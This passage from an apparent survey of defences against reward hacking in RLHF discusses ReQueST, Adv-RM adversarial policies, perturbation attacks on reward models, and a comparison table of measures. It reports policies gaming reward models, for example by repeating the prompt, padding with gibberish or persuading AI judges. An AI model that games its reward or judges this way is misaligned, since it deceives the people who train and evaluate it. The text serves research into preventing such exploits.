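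This is a form of majority voting, so it has the same weakness as the self-judging methods that trained a policy toward its own most common answer. New samples show which responses the reward model now has to score, and agreement among them shows which ones the policy is most likely to produce, but neither shows which ones people prefer. Ackermann and colleagues found no public code, so they wrote their own version of the artificial comparisons. It did worse than standard training in three of four settings, although the original implementation might do better.

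### Asking about behaviour before it happens

Fresh labels on a policy's outputs usually catch an exploit only after the policy has begun to use it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method called ReQueST that asks people about imaginary behaviour first. It needs a model of the environment that predicts the result of each action. With this, it constructs four kinds of trajectory:

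- those on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most
- those with the highest predicted reward, which may be exploits
- those with the lowest predicted reward, which may be dangerous
- those least like the trajectories already labelled

A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, the reward models learn from the labels, and the process repeats. An agent acts on the learned reward only after these rounds are finished.

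In a navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal region in the lower left of a square and avoid a trap in the upper right. The initial demonstrations moved up and to the right towards the goal, so the reward model wrongly predicted even higher reward for going further in that direction. The first high-reward queries therefore fell in the upper right corner. The user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before any agent could exploit it.

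Reddy and colleagues then tested agents that started next to the trap. The reward model trained with ReQueST recognised every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents whose reward models had learned only from real trajectories entered it 75% of the time, because those trajectories had started in the opposite corner and never reached the trap.

The researchers designed this test so that ordinary data would not reveal the danger. When training and testing conditions were the same, ReQueST did no better than learning from real trajectories in this task or in a handwritten-digit recognition task, and sometimes did worse. Removing only the high-reward queries didn't reduce performance in the navigation task, so the other queries could apparently find the same error. In a car-racing game, however, ReQueST did better than learning from real trajectories even when training and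 testing conditions matched. The low-reward queries mattered most there because they supplied otherwise rare examples of driving off the road.

In every experiment, a program that knew the true reward simulated the user. Real people may struggle to judge imaginary behaviour, particularly if it looks unrealistic, and an exploit that looks good can still fool them. An accurate model of the environment is also hard to learn in complex settings, and the researchers wrote the one for the navigation task by hand.

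### Training a policy to attack the reward model

A language model can write imaginary responses without a model of the environment, so the main problem is finding the ones worth judging. Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, trains a separate adversarial policy to find them. This policy gets a high reward for responses that the target reward model scores above the starting policy's average but a second reward model scores very low. Adv-RM keeps only the responses for which the two reward models' scores differ by an unusually large amount.

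Adv-RM then pairs each of these responses with an above-average ordinary response to the same prompt and automatically labels the ordinary one as better. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, retrain the reward model from scratch, and repeat the attack on the new model. The attack no longer worked after two rounds.

They also attacked three leading reward models and asked people to compare the resulting pairs of responses. The annotators agreed that the adversarial response was worse in 100% of pairs for a reward model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for one with 70 billion, and 79% for one with 340 billion. The 27-billion model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion model to responses without punctuation. These errors are serious, but the two lower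 percentages suggest that some automatic labels would be wrong.

With the refitted reward models, the quality of an eight-billion-parameter policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the simulation with a gold reward model, the best quality reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that overoptimisation began later. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed (83.3% to 84.0%), another sign that standard tests miss many exploitable errors. Two rounds of Adv-RM tripled the compute, from 224 to 672 GPU hours. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

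The adversary looks for disagreement between the reward models, so it can't find errors that both share. A failed attack is also weak evidence of robustness to other kinds of attack. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked reward models by misspelling words, replacing words or inserting irrelevant sentences. Training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against the others, while combining several kinds of training gave broader protection. They also found that a reward model can look more robust than it is if the attacker gets too few attempts.

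Tamber and colleagues' training method needs no human labels because it penalises the reward model whenever corrupting a response raises its score. When they used the resulting reward models to train language models, they saw less reward hacking. But the method requires changes that reliably make a response worse, such as inserting a random sentence. Making an answer warmer or longer may improve it or may exploit the reward model, and only a judge can tell which.

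Updating the reward model and the policy together is harder still. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model against a policy that samples several responses and picks the highest-scoring one. It identifies instability as the main challenge, because each update to the reward model changes the policy's target. Bukharin and colleagues instead finish training each reward model before training a policy against it, as in ordinary iterated reward learning.

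### The measures compared

Researchers have tested most of these measures separately, with different models and judges, so the results in this table can't be used to rank them. "New human labels" means labels beyond the original comparisons.

| Measure | Failure addressed | New human labels? | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or early stopping | Policy moves beyond the reward model's data | No | Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping early | Leaves the reward model's errors in place |
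| Pessimistic objectives | Chance errors about rarely compared responses | No | Best AlpacaEval 2 gain for Rashidinejad and Tian: 18.5% to 31.5% | Consistent errors in the labels |
| Ensembles and weight averaging | Errors that differ between reward models | No | Ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it | Errors that all members share |
| Importance weighting | Reward model too simple to fit old and new responses | No | Win rate rose from 62.9% to 73.6%, probably helped by moving the reference | Responses missing from the old data |
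| Reward Learning on Policy | Reward model lacks data on current outputs | No | A re-implementation did worse than standard training in three of four settings | Mistakes the policy makes confidently |
| ReQueST | Exploits and dangers the policy hasn't reached | Yes | No failures in the navigation test, against 75% without it | Needs a model of the environment; untested with real users |
| Adversarial training | Exploits missing from the data | No | Training improved for two to three times as many steps | Shared errors and unfamiliar attacks |
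| Fresh labels on current outputs | Exploits the policy has begun to use | Yes | Atari agents recovered from temporary hacking | Flaws that judges miss or reward |
| Pooling comparisons and restarting the policy | Lost coverage and lasting exploits | Yes, in each round | Overoptimisation shrank over four simulated rounds | Tested with a judge that the policy couldn't fool |
| Foresighted policy optimisation | Policy ignores its effect on the next reward model | Yes, in each round | The version without access to true reward won 54.6% of decided comparisons | Judges whom the policy can influence |
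| Known answers for some problems | Policy persuades an AI judge | Yes, unless a program can check answers | Known answers for 10% of problems kept accuracy stable | Tasks without definite answers |
| Filtering data after an audit | Habits spread through reused outputs | No | OpenAI removed creature words but published no controlled test | Habits that nobody thinks to look for |
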